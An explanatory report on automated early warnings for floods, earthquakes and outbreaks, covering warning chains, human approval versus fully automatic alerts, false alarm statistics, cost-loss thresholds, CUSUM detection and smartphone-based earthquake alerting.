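# Automated Warnings of Disasters, Infrastructure Failure and Disease Outbreaks, and the Human Role in Acting on Them

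## What is a machine-issued warning, and what has to follow it?

A disaster warning is a message about a coming harm that reaches people while they can still do something about it. For most of history, people gave these warnings after seeing the danger or hearing about it. Computers now do much of that work, using data from seismometers, river gauges, satellites and hospital records to estimate whether something dangerous is under way. A machine-issued warning is an alert that a computer raises from such data. In many systems, a person still has to approve the alert before the public receives it. In others, the alert goes out before anyone has looked at the data, and the officials on duty get it on their phones at the same time as everyone else.

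An alert protects people only if someone acts on it, for example by leaving a river valley or closing a school, so specialists define a warning system broadly. *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action*, from the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, uses the definition that the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) adopted in 2017. Under that definition, a warning system includes monitoring, forecasting, risk assessment, communication and preparedness, and its purpose is "timely action to reduce disaster risks in advance of hazardous events".

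### The warning chain

A flood warning might start with a gauge upstream of a town that measures the river's height every few minutes. Software combines the readings with a rain forecast to estimate the chance that the river will top its banks within six hours. A person or program then decides whether to warn, usually by comparing that chance with a threshold, the level of estimated danger at which the system raises an alarm. If the chance is high enough, a message goes out to phones, radios and sirens on the flood plain, and residents move their cars and walk uphill. Sensing, estimating the danger, deciding to warn, delivering the message and taking protective action make up the warning chain, which works only if every step does.

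In July 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first messages about the threat within 10 minutes, according to Global Issues' *From Japan to Rwanda, early warnings are saving lives* (2026). Governments then had to decide what to do on their own coasts. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people. On the far side of the Pacific, in the Galápagos Islands, Ecuador moved more than 2,300 people out of high-risk areas hours before waves of about 1.3 metres came ashore.

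Those hours are the lead time, the time between a warning reaching people and the harm arriving. The hazard sets an upper limit on it. *The role of artificial intelligence for early warning systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) gives seconds for earthquakes, hours to days for floods, hurricanes and landslides after rain, and weeks to months for droughts. Sensing the hazard, estimating the risk, deciding to warn and delivering the message all use up part of that time. *Disaster warning systems race to keep pace with galloping climate risks* (Jessop, Aquino and Sharma, 2026) reports that Peru has 528 glacial lakes at risk of overflowing, and that the authorities have only 15 to 20 minutes to get people out once a debris flow begins. An official there who took ten minutes to approve a message would use up at least half of the time available.

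The United Nations divides early warning into four pillars: knowledge of the risk, observation and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. The decision to warn falls between forecasting and communication and has no pillar of its own.

Researchers applying artificial intelligence to warnings have mostly worked on the early stages. Tiggeloven and colleagues sorted 324 papers by pillar and found 55% on knowledge of the risk, 38% on forecasting, 6% on communication and 1% on response. In about four in five of the places those papers covered, the work was a research case study with no prototype or working system. *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, collects many use cases for detection but none in which AI helps to deliver a warning or guide the response.

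Counts of papers and use cases reflect what researchers have worked on, though, and agencies may be ahead of the research. China's weather service has built a system named MAZU that covers the whole warning chain, according to ITU's *Leveraging AI to Enhance Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems*. It includes forecasting tools, AI-written disaster reports, and a phone app that sends alerts and evacuation guidance directly to the public.

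### People and machines in the chain

People can carry out the whole warning process without automation. In an eastern suburb of Lima, Raquel Izarra climbs to the roof twice a day in the rainy season, reads a homemade rain gauge and sends the figure to the authorities by WhatsApp. More than 60 other volunteers do the same. They know from experience that several days of steady rain will trigger a flow down the ravine above them, so they start giving warnings then.

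In Nepal in August 2026, a similar reliance on people failed in one place and saved lives in another. The country had monsoon flood warning systems, but Jessop and colleagues report that a glacier's collapse released a torrent so fast that it swept many people away before they could transmit the data that would have triggered a warning. More than 1,000 people died, according to ABC Color's *La mortalidad en los países con sistemas de alerta temprana por desastres* (2026). Further down the valley, where no official alert came, a headmaster, Rajendra Dawadi, evacuated 900 pupils after people upstream telephoned.

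Machines can do the same jobs, including the last one. An earthquake alert, for example, can automatically brake a train or shut a gas valve. The decision to warn matters most for the public, and engineers distinguish levels of human involvement in it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the warning before it goes out, as when a forecaster reads a flood model's output and then sends the warning. With a human on the loop, the machine sends the warning and a person can stop, correct or cancel it. For example, a gauge might text a village as soon as the river passes a set height, and a duty officer who sees that the gauge is broken can text a correction. A fully automatic warning leaves no time for a person to intervene, as when phones sound a few seconds before an earthquake's shaking arrives.

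Whether a warning system has a human on the loop or is fully automatic depends on lead time as much as on design. An officer monitoring the same software has time to correct a warning when a flood is six hours away, but not when earthquake shaking is six seconds away. People still make decisions in a fully automatic system, but they make them in advance, when they choose the threshold for issuing a warning.

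Official guidance leaves the degree of human oversight fairly open. UNDRR's *Leveraging AI to enhance multi-hazard early warning systems*, a summary of the UN report that also describes MAZU, treats AI as an aid to institutions and experts and asks for "human oversight for life-safety decisions". That phrase could mean either that a person approves each message or that a person watches messages go out.

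### Hits, misses and false alarms

A warning system makes an error when it gives no warning of a real event, called a miss, or warns of an event that doesn't happen, called a false alarm. A warning followed by the event is a hit. The counts below are invented and cover one town's flood warnings over 1,000 days.

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 (hits) | 12 (false alarms) | 20 |
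| No warning | 2 (misses) | 978 (quiet days) | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of real events that the system warned of, here 8 of 10 floods, or 80%. Precision is the share of warnings followed by the event, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by the event, here 12 of 20, or 60%, and always equals one minus the precision. The false alarm rate, which is easily confused with the false alarm ratio, is the share of harmless days on which the system raised an alarm, here 12 of 990, or about 1.2%.

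The same twelve false alarms can therefore appear as 60% or as 1.2%, and both figures are correct. A resident deciding whether to believe the next alert needs the 60% figure. The figures differ so much because floods are rare in the example, and high precision is hard to achieve for rare events however good the sensors are. Lowering the warning threshold would catch some of the missed floods but add false alarms.

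The table also leaves out timing. Suppose three of the eight hits reached people after the water did. The hit rate would still be 80%, but only five of the ten floods would have had a usable warning. A hit rate means little unless its publisher also states the minimum lead time for a warning to count as a hit.

If a health agency acts on an early signal of an outbreak and the disease dies out, the warning may be recorded as a false alarm.

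### Who may warn

Contradictory official-looking messages can be worse than a single one, so many governments restrict who may issue warnings. In South Africa, only the national weather service may issue severe weather warnings, to ensure a "single authoritative voice", according to the register of alerting authorities kept by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather. In the United States, a policy statement that followed a public draft of December 1989 made the National Weather Service the single official voice for severe weather, hurricane, flood and tsunami warnings. But WMO's *Public Weather Services (PWS) world map*, an older survey, lists several countries with no provision giving their weather service exclusive rights.

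Civil protection agencies and local governments usually order evacuations, and health ministries and public health agencies announce outbreaks. In Japan, the weather agency coordinates with prefectures and towns. PreventionWeb's *Japan's pioneering early warning system offers blueprint for climate adaptation efforts* describes J-Alert, the satellite system that Japanese authorities use to broadcast warnings to local media and community centres.

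Private companies now issue warnings too. The American Meteorological Society's *Best Practices for the Dissemination of Weather Warnings to the Public* says that many weather firms produce their own warnings besides relaying the government's. Google sends earthquake alerts to Android phones in many countries. According to WMO's *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems* (2026), Véronique Bouchet, a senior WMO director, argued at a December 2025 workshop that national weather services must remain the authoritative source even as AI makes forecasts faster and cheaper. WMO has a stake in this question because its members are the states that run those services. Its case is strong wherever a competent national service exists, but weaker where the service has few instruments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pointed out that some European countries have more weather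 stations of global standard than the whole of Africa.

### How the message travels

Phones carry a growing share of warnings, by several routes. Cell broadcast sends one message to every phone connected to chosen masts. It needs no app or subscription (ITU, *Early Warnings for All*, 2026), and it reaches people passing through as readily as residents. An opt-in telephone list reaches only the numbers that residents have registered, so it misses visitors and anyone who never heard of the list. Some authorities instead ask mobile operators to text the phones in a given area. Haiti has sent more than 100,000 flood alerts this way. Apps can add maps and detailed instructions, but only for people who have installed them and have a data connection.

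Sirens and loudspeakers work without phones and can wake a sleeping town, but a siren gives no detail about what is coming or where to go. Radio and television reach people indoors. Because every channel has gaps, planners combine them. Armenia's draft plan, summarised by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2026), uses websites, apps, text messages, cell broadcast and interruptions to television and radio programmes. Combining channels is easier if the sender writes the alert once in the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard file format that phones, broadcasters and social media services can all process.

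People are some of the most effective channels for warnings. Global Issues reports that a tea farmer in Rwanda's Karongi district heard through women's cooperatives, text messages, local radio and loudspeakers that heavy rain would come within 48 hours. The farmer had time to reinforce the terraces, clear the water channels and store the dried leaves. Before Cyclone Gezani reached Madagascar in February 2026, the Malagasy Red Cross sent volunteers door to door.

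### How much of the world has warnings

In March 2022 Guterres announced Early Warnings for All, a UN programme to protect every person on Earth with warning systems by the end of 2027. At the time, a third of the world's people were not covered by such systems, according to WMO (2023). The United Nations' *EarlyWarnings FastFacts* (2025) puts the cost at $3.1 billion over five years, or roughly 40 cents per person in total. The programme had received about $2 billion by November 2026.

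In their latest annual count, published on November 11, 2026, UNDRR and WMO found that 136 countries, 70% of the total, report some capacity to warn of several kinds of hazard. That is 17 more than in March 2025 and 143% more than in 2015. Only 64 countries, about a third, have capability in all four pillars of early warning. Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana* reports that 38 countries had working cell broadcast in June 2026 and another 17 were in the final stages of building it.

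ITU reports that mobile networks already cover 98.9% of the world's population, yet around 140 countries have no inclusive mobile warning system. The UN report estimates that $500 million would extend cell broadcast to every country and maintain it for three years.

The figure of 136 counts governments that report having a system, however basic. When WMO assessed 62 countries itself, half had only basic capacity and 16% had less than that, according to L'Orient Today's *UN weather agency urges action to close gaps in disaster warning systems*. In a 2025 Lloyd's Register Foundation poll, 80% of people who said they had lived through a disaster in the previous five years said they had received at least one warning. The share was 95% in East Asia and 47% in Central and Western Africa, and in poorer countries fewer than half of the people warned were able to act.

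To show what is at stake, UN officials often point out that disaster mortality is 6.1 times lower in countries with substantial or comprehensive warning systems than in those with limited or moderate ones. This correlation cannot be attributed entirely to warnings, because countries with good systems also tend to be richer, with stronger buildings and better hospitals. The ratio also depends on how analysts group countries, and is eight in the United Nations' 2025 fact sheet.

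Guterres repeated the 2027 goal at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. By then, UNDRR head Kamal Kishore had conceded that the world was unlikely to meet it, and a UNDRR newsletter was already inviting African governments to discuss work "by and beyond 2027" (UNDRR, 2026). Recent progress supports Kishore's view. Close to 60 countries still report no system, and at the recent pace of 17 in a little over a year, they would not all report one until around 2030 or later. Africa alone needs another $5 billion to $10 billion, according to James Kinyangi of the African Development Bank, who told Jessop and colleagues that more than 20 countries there still lack the money and technical help to build the basic infrastructure.

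## How does a system decide when to sound the alarm?

When a country has sensors and a way to reach people's phones, someone must still choose the threshold for a warning. A sensible threshold depends on how rare the event is and how much harm an unnecessary warning does compared with a missed one. For serious hazards, the best threshold is often much lower than people expect.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

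Suppose a hazard strikes a town on one day in 1,000, or roughly once every three years. A detector catches 95% of these events and raises an alarm on 1% of harmless days. Over 100,000 days, the hazard strikes 100 times and the detector catches 95 of them. On the other 99,900 days, it raises 999 false alarms. So 8.7% of its 1,094 alarms come before a real event.

The general formula, with s for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, is:

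precision = (s × H) ÷ (s × H + (1 − s) × F)

The result is low because most days are quiet, and each quiet day is a chance for a false alarm. Catching every event would raise the precision only to 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. For rare events, reducing false alarms therefore improves precision far more than catching the last few missed events. An alarm with 8.7% precision is still informative, because it raises the chance of disaster that day from 0.1% to 8.7%.

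Accuracy, the share of days on which the system was right, is a poor guide here. The detector is right on 99.0% of days, but a broken one that never sounds would be right on 99.9%. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) describes the same problem in many standard scores, which favour higher and higher thresholds as events become rarer, however good the underlying signal is. An agency that chose its software by such a score could end up with a system that almost never warns.

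### The cost–loss rule

An alarm that is wrong more than nine times in ten can still be worth acting on if protection costs little compared with the loss it would avoid. Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of protective action and L the loss that the action would avoid. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average whenever p is greater than C ÷ L. This is the cost–loss rule, and meteorologists have used versions of it since the 1920s.

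Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour of work worth $10 when they run up the hill, responding costs $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The villagers should therefore respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. A boy who followed this rule might be wrong up to nine times in ten and still help the village, but the villagers in the story lost patience after two or three false cries.

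Suppose that evacuating the town costs 1 unit and avoids a loss of 50. Evacuating is then worthwhile when the probability of disaster is above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. After an alarm the probability is 8.7%, so people should leave even though most alarms are false. Over the 100,000 days, the town would lose 100 × 50 = 5,000 units without warnings. If it evacuated at every alarm, it would spend 1,094 units on evacuations and lose 250 in the five events the detector missed, for a total of 1,344. Perfect warnings would cost 100 units, so the detector provides about three quarters of the possible saving.

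The cost of acting on an alert, relative to the loss it could prevent, varies enormously between users. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) compare crouching under a desk, which costs almost nothing and may prevent a serious injury, with an emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which costs more than $250 million. They also give the hypothetical example of a printer who can spend $200 to stop the presses before strong shaking jams them and causes $1,000 of damage. Even perfect alerts could save that printer at most 80% of the loss.

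### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold brings both more hits and more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose name comes from radar, plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line. A good detector's curve rises steeply towards the top left corner, where the system would catch everything and raise no false alarms. Better sensors or software can shift the whole curve, but changing the threshold only moves the system along it.

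The table adds an invented strict setting and an invented loose one to the town's detector.

| Setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Alarms in 100,000 days | Precision | Total cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 170 | 41% | 1,670 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 1,094 | 8.7% | 1,344 |
| Loose | 99% | 5% | 5,094 | 1.9% | 5,144 |

The strict setting has by far the highest precision, but it costs more than the middle one because it misses 30 events. The loose setting misses only one event, but it is worse than having no warnings at all. Loosening the setting is worthwhile only if more than 2% of the added alarms are real. Going from strict to middle adds 924 alarms, of which 25 (2.7%) are real, so that step is worthwhile. Going from middle to loose adds 4,000 alarms, of which only 4 (0.1%) are real.

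Minson and her co-authors ran a similar exercise for earthquakes. They imagined an ideal system that determines an earthquake's size and location the moment it starts. The only remaining uncertainty is how hard the ground will shake at the user's site, which typically varies by a factor of two. They then simulated 10 million earthquakes for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20% of the acceleration of gravity, which is very strong shaking.

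If an earthquake warning system alerts one user whenever the probability of damage exceeds 50%, it misses 72% of the damaging earthquakes, and 31% of its alerts are false. Raising the threshold to 90% cuts false alerts to 6% but misses 98% of the damaging earthquakes. Lowering it to 10% misses only 27%, but 70% of the alerts are false. Misses are common because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and a few of the small ones shake a site much harder than expected. For a user whose avoidable damage is 100 times the cost of acting, a 50% threshold removes 28% of the preventable cost. A 5% threshold removes 80%, although 79% of its alerts are false.

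These figures pair misses with the false alarm ratio, so they do not form a ROC curve, which uses the false alarm rate. That rate has no fixed value for earthquakes, because the number of harmless tremors a system correctly ignores depends on the smallest tremor the analyst counts.

Some designers start with the number of false alarms that users will tolerate, instead of weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed events. *A statistical approach to crowdsourced smartphone-based earthquake early warning systems* (2015) takes this approach for a network of volunteers' phones, on the grounds that too many false alarms would lead people to abandon it. Designers collect a long run of data from periods without earthquakes and set the threshold so that stray vibrations cross it about once a year. If a stray vibration arrived every ten seconds, only about one in three million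 could trigger an alarm. Allowing one false alarm a year still implies a trade-off between false alarms and missed earthquakes, even if nobody calculates it.

### Waiting for more data

A system can reduce both misses and false alarms by collecting more data before deciding, but waiting uses up lead time. Earthquakes are the extreme case, because small and large ones begin alike and a system can only follow the rupture as it grows. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated the best that a system with no technical delays could do. For someone 100 km away who wants alerts for light shaking, it could send one after about 4 seconds, roughly 25 seconds before the main waves arrive. For someone 65 km away who wants alerts only for strong shaking, at 10% of gravity, it would have to wait about 18 seconds to be sure the earthquake was big enough,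 and by then the waves would be arriving.

A low threshold gives earlier alerts and fewer misses. Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom (2022), in *How low should we alert?*, looked for a compromise for ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system on the US west coast. Their best thresholds gave the most correct alerts and the longest warning times, while keeping most precautionary alerts to areas where people are likely to feel at least some shaking.

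Slower hazards leave time to wait for better data before acting. Suppose that a flood warning six hours ahead avoids the full loss of 50 units, a warning two hours ahead avoids only 30 because some people can no longer get out, and an evacuation costs 1 unit. If the probability of a flood is 8.7%, evacuating now saves about 3.3 units on average, after subtracting the cost of the evacuation. Waiting four hours for conclusive data saves only 2.5, so it is better to go now, even though many evacuations will prove unnecessary. If the probability were only 3%, evacuating now would save 0.5 units and waiting would save 0.9. The same calculation applies to a check by a duty officer, which also uses up lead time to gain accuracy.

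### Adding up weak evidence

Many dangers begin with a small, lasting change rather than a single dramatic reading. Sequential tests can detect such changes as the data arrive. One of the best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954.

CUSUM keeps a running total. For each new reading, the software works out how many standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) the reading lies above normal. It subtracts a small allowance, usually half the shift that engineers want to catch, and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the software resets it to zero. When the total passes a fixed limit, the alarm sounds. A second total can track drops in the readings in the same way.

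*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, gives an example with simulated readings that normally average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth reading onwards, the true average rises to about 56.5. The allowance is 0.5 and the limit is 5.

| Reading | Value | Standard deviations from normal | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.7 | +2.14 | 2.13 |
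| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | +0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | +1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | +1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | +1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | +1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | +1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The highest reading, 60.7, came before anything had changed, and the total soon fell back. After the change, no single reading was unusual, but together they pushed the total past the limit on the twelfth. A simpler chart that reacts only to single readings more than three standard deviations from normal would never have raised an alarm.

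With these settings, CUSUM averages 465 readings between false alarms and takes about 10 readings to catch a shift of one standard deviation. The simpler chart averages 370 readings between false alarms and takes about 44 to catch the same shift. It catches very large shifts slightly sooner, though, so engineers often run both.

An average of 465 readings between false alarms is fine in a factory that takes a few measurements a day, but a river gauge that reports every minute would raise a false alarm about every eight hours. Raising the limit increases the detection delay much more slowly than the time between false alarms. By the standard approximation, raising it from 5 to 12 would cut false alarms on that gauge to about one a year, and detecting the same shift would take about 24 minutes instead of 10.

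Engineers can state their tolerance for false alarms in several ways. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes a minimum average time between false alarms, a maximum chance of one within a fixed period, and a maximum chance of one ever occurring. The operator of a dam siren may find a limit on the chance of any false alarm in ten years more useful than a minimum average time between them.

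According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), CUSUM gives the shortest worst-case average delay for a given average time between false alarms, provided that the readings are independent and follow one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. But other tests are faster for many of the times at which the change could occur. Real data also have regular cycles that break the assumptions. In *Outage Identification from Electricity Market Data*, Hoseinpour, Shekhar and Dvorkin (2026) used CUSUM to detect failed power lines from electricity prices in a simplified model of a US grid. Prices peak every morning and evening, so the researchers ran the test on the change from one price to the next. They set the alarm limit based on a tolerable frequency of false alarms, such as one a week.

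### Calibration and incomplete records

How well the cost–loss rule works depends on the accuracy of the probability that goes into it. A forecaster or model is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply, so that floods follow about 10% of its 10% flood forecasts. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states the rule for perfectly calibrated forecasts, then estimates the value of its own icing forecasts at many cost–loss ratios. It does not adopt the rule's threshold for real use.

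Calibration is hard to check for rare events because there are so few to count. Suppose a model gives a probability of 2% on 100 occasions. If it is calibrated, about two events should follow. If the true probability is 4%, there is still nearly a one in four chance of seeing two or fewer, so the model could be wrong by a factor of two and still appear calibrated. The town's detector raises about four alarms a year, so a decade would yield about forty alarms and three or four real events. Earthquake researchers have the same difficulty. The 2019 study by Minson and colleagues relied on simulated earthquakes because even large databases of strong shaking are too small for robust statistics.

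Another problem, according to Reichstein, Benson and colleagues (2025) in *Early warning of complex climate risk with integrated artificial intelligence*, is that models trained on past data work only where conditions resemble that data, and some climate hazards have no precedent. They suggest training models on many climates at once, because an extreme in one place may be normal in another. They also suggest having models flag when users should not trust them.

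The records themselves can be wrong. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a Google model whose training and precision measurements relied on floods reported in the news. A correct alert therefore counts as a false alarm if the press didn't report the flood. When the team checked 100 alerts per continent by hand, many of the supposed false alarms turned out to be real floods. If 40 of 100 alerts come before a flood but the press reports only 25 of those floods, the measured precision is 25% instead of the true 40%. An agency that believed the lower figure might raise its alert threshold and start missing floods in the places with the fewest reporters.

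Gaps in the records can also make a system look more accurate than it is, because an unrecorded flood doesn't count as a miss when the system fails to warn of it. To calculate the hit rate, Google used a separate international database of disasters and left out countries with fewer than ten recorded events, since their scores would be mostly noise.

A successful warning can also distort the record, because if a town evacuates or an engineer closes a bridge in time, there may be no disaster to show that the alarm was right. Reichstein and colleagues note that judging such a warning means estimating what would have happened without it.

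### Limits of the rule

Most disaster warnings are meant to save lives, so L must include a price for a life. Li, Beck and colleagues (2026) use €1.67 million in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk*. Their method chooses the threshold that minimises the expected cost of rebuilding, deaths, detours and lost time, and recalculates it as sensor data arrive. For a Swedish lifting bridge with a cracked member, the best threshold near the damage was a predicted failure risk of about 0.06%, and the method did not recommend immediate closure.

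Raising the costs assigned to rebuilding and deaths, relative to those of disrupted traffic, lowered the threshold, and with a large enough increase the bridge would have been closed at once. The test was retrospective and used some sensor readings that managers would not yet have had, but it shows how much the decision can depend on the assumed value of a life. In the town, doubling L would halve the threshold to 1%.

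The rule also adds up costs and losses as if they fell on one person. In an evacuation, a day labourer loses wages and a salaried official may lose nothing, but the official takes the blame for failing to warn. Cost-loss ratios also differ. A healthy resident might have a ratio of 2%, and a hospital that would endanger intensive-care patients by moving them might have one of 20%. After an 8.7% alarm, the resident should evacuate and the hospital should not, but a single siren gives both the same warning. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, has analysed the problem by modelling those who issue warnings separately from those who receive them.

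Roulston and Smith would rather have forecasters publish probabilities and let users decide, since any yes-or-no warning relies on an unstated assumption about the users' costs. This suits a power company or a hospital with its own planners, but it is much less useful to a family with ten minutes to leave, who need someone else to pick the threshold.

The rule also ignores how each alarm affects people's response to the next. Roulston and Smith built a model that assumes, without measuring it, that fewer people comply when the threshold is low and false alarms are common. In one simple version, the best threshold for a very cheap precaution rises from almost zero to 58%, close to the 60% that the UK Met Office then used for its early warnings of severe weather. For rare events and users who are very intolerant of false alarms, however, raising the threshold reduces costs by less than 5%,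 because those users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are rare.

If everyone in the town responds, the middle setting saves 3,656 units over the 100,000 days and the strict setting saves 3,330. If the middle setting's extra false alarms made people even 10% less likely to leave, the strict setting would be the better choice.

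## How are earthquake alerts sent without anyone checking them?

Earthquake alerts are fully automatic because there is no time for a person to check them. No one can predict when a fault will slip, so a system can only react once the ground has begun to move, and then has seconds to send an alert before the damaging waves arrive. People look at the data afterwards.

### Outrunning the waves

An earthquake sends two main kinds of wave through the ground. Primary waves (P-waves) travel at about 6 km a second and do little damage. Secondary waves (S-waves) travel at 3 to 4 km a second and cause most of the destruction, according to ETV Bharat's *How Google Warned Android Users Seconds Before Venezuela's Earthquakes Struck* (2026). Sensors near the source detect the P-waves first. An alert then travels at close to the speed of light, so it can reach distant places before the S-waves do.

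If the S-waves travel at 3.5 km a second and the first alert goes out 8 seconds after the earthquake starts, the lead time in seconds is the distance from the earthquake in kilometres divided by 3.5, minus 8.

| Distance from the source | S-waves arrive after | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 5.7 s | None (alert 2.3 s late) |
| 28 km | 8.0 s | 0 s |
| 50 km | 14.3 s | 6.3 s |
| 100 km | 28.6 s | 20.6 s |
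| 200 km | 57.1 s | 49.1 s |

Within 28 km of the source is a blind zone where the shaking arrives before the alert, and the shaking is usually worst there. On June 8, 2026, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck off Mindanao in the Philippines. Android users in General Santos City got no alert because they were too close to the epicentre, while users in Davao City, further away, got one before the shaking, a government seismology official told SunStar Davao (*Phivolcs*, 2026).

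Every second of delay extends the blind zone by 3.5 km. If a duty seismologist took 10 seconds to approve the alert, the zone would grow from 28 km to 63 km, and someone 100 km away would get about 10 seconds of warning instead of 20. A 30-second check would leave no warning for anyone within 133 km. In a moderate earthquake, almost all the damage falls within that distance, so the only people still warned in time would be those who hardly needed it.

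### Seismometer networks

Magnitude measures the size of the earthquake, and intensity measures the shaking at one place. On the Modified Mercalli scale, an intensity of 3 is weak shaking, 4 is light, 5 is moderate and 8 is severe.

Mexico launched the first public earthquake warning system in 1991, according to WTOP News' *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (2026). ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs, has nearly 1,700 stations in California, Oregon and Washington. It also draws data from neighbouring states such as Nevada, according to a news report on the website of US Congressman Kevin Mullin.

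Each station continuously sends its readings to processing centres. Software there compares each new reading with the station's usual background and counts a sudden jump as a trigger. A single trigger is weak evidence of an earthquake, since a passing lorry can cause one. ShakeAlert therefore needs data from at least four sensors, its chief scientist, Jeff McGuire, told FOX 5 DC (*USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website*).

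The software then looks for the place and starting time that best explain when each station triggered. If the P-waves reach one station two seconds before another, the source is about 12 km closer to the first. Latitude, longitude, depth and starting time make four unknowns, so in principle the software needs at least four arrival times to determine them. It estimates the magnitude from how strongly the ground moves in the first seconds, corrected for distance, because a small earthquake nearby and a large one far away can move a sensor by the same amount.

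The software uses the earthquake's location and magnitude to estimate the intensity across the region and mark out the area to warn. Wireless Emergency Alerts, the US government's cell broadcast service, covers places where ShakeAlert expects at least light shaking from an earthquake of magnitude 5.0 or more, according to a ShakeAlert (2025) event summary. The MyShake phone app has a lower minimum for delivery, "weak" shaking, which many people won't notice, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) reports.

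Early estimates can be too high as well as too low. On June 24, 2026, ShakeAlert overestimated the size of a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, and the warning area stretched to Reno, more than 180 miles (290 km) away. In *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (Palma, 2026), Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said that an alert followed by mild or no shaking was better than a narrow warning area that left out people who needed the alert.

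Japan's system follows the same steps but also uses sensors on the seabed. After the magnitude 9.0 earthquake and tsunami of 2011, Japan laid thousands of miles of cable and sensors there, close to where its largest earthquakes begin. WTOP News reports that this network has added about 20 seconds to earthquake warnings. S-waves travelling at 3.5 km a second cover 70 km in that time.

### Phones as seismometers

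Dense seismometer networks are expensive, and few countries have one that warns the public. Simon (2026), writing for Harvard University, counts seven government-run systems worldwide. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts instead uses the accelerometers in phones, which also let the screen rotate when the phone is tilted.

*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Android's system detects earthquakes. A phone takes part when it is plugged in and lying still. If a program on the phone detects a sudden change in acceleration, the phone sends its readings and a deliberately approximate location to Google's servers. Things other than earthquakes can also trigger phones, so the servers test whether the pattern of triggers fits waves spreading from a single source. Once the fit is good enough, the software declares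 an earthquake and estimates its location, depth and magnitude.

Google sends an alert when an earthquake's estimated magnitude exceeds 4.5. A "Be Aware" message, for weak or light shaking, is an ordinary notification with its own sound, which doesn't play on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. A "Take Action" message, for shaking of intensity 5 or more, fills the screen and sounds even on silenced phones. According to Digital Trends' *Google is bringing Android earthquake alerts to more than 200 regions*, Google extended the service from 98 to more than 200 countries and regions in October 2026, and the alerts now have a middle level, "Be Ready".

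A single phone is a poor seismometer, but large numbers of phones can make up for this. When a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Marmara Sea, west of Istanbul, on April 23, 2025, 560 phones triggered within about 30 km, where the official Turkish network had two stations. Phones along the coast detected the waves first. Mousavi and colleagues expect seismic networks to have the advantage where few people live. According to the Alaska Earthquake Center, alerts reach only Android phones that are online and have earthquake alerts and location turned on.

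### Why large earthquakes look small at first

In a large earthquake, the break spreads along the fault at a few kilometres a second, and the software can measure only the part that has already broken. Google's estimates for the Marmara earthquake rose as the data came in. I calculated the last column of the table by assuming that S-waves travel at 3.5 km a second, and the other figures are from Mousavi and colleagues.

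| Time after start | Estimated magnitude | "Be Aware" radius | "Take Action" radius | S-waves had reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 s | 4.83 | 70 km | none | 19 km |
| 8.9 s | 5.03 | 92 km | 10 km | 31 km |
| 10.9 s | 5.58 | 234 km | 14 km | 38 km |
| 12.7 s | 5.82 | 329 km | 28 km | 44 km |
| 17.1 s | 6.04 | 365 km | 29 km | 60 km |

The lower-level alerts covered areas well ahead of the S-waves, but the top-level alerts never did, because at each step the S-waves had already crossed the whole area that the software classed as in serious danger.

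A magnitude 6.2 earthquake is over in several seconds, but the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in south-east Türkiye on February 6, 2023, took more than a minute to break more than 300 km of fault. An alert sent after ten seconds had to rely on data from a small fraction of that rupture. Beyond a certain size, the strength of the first few seconds of shaking also stops increasing with the final magnitude, which seismologists call saturation.

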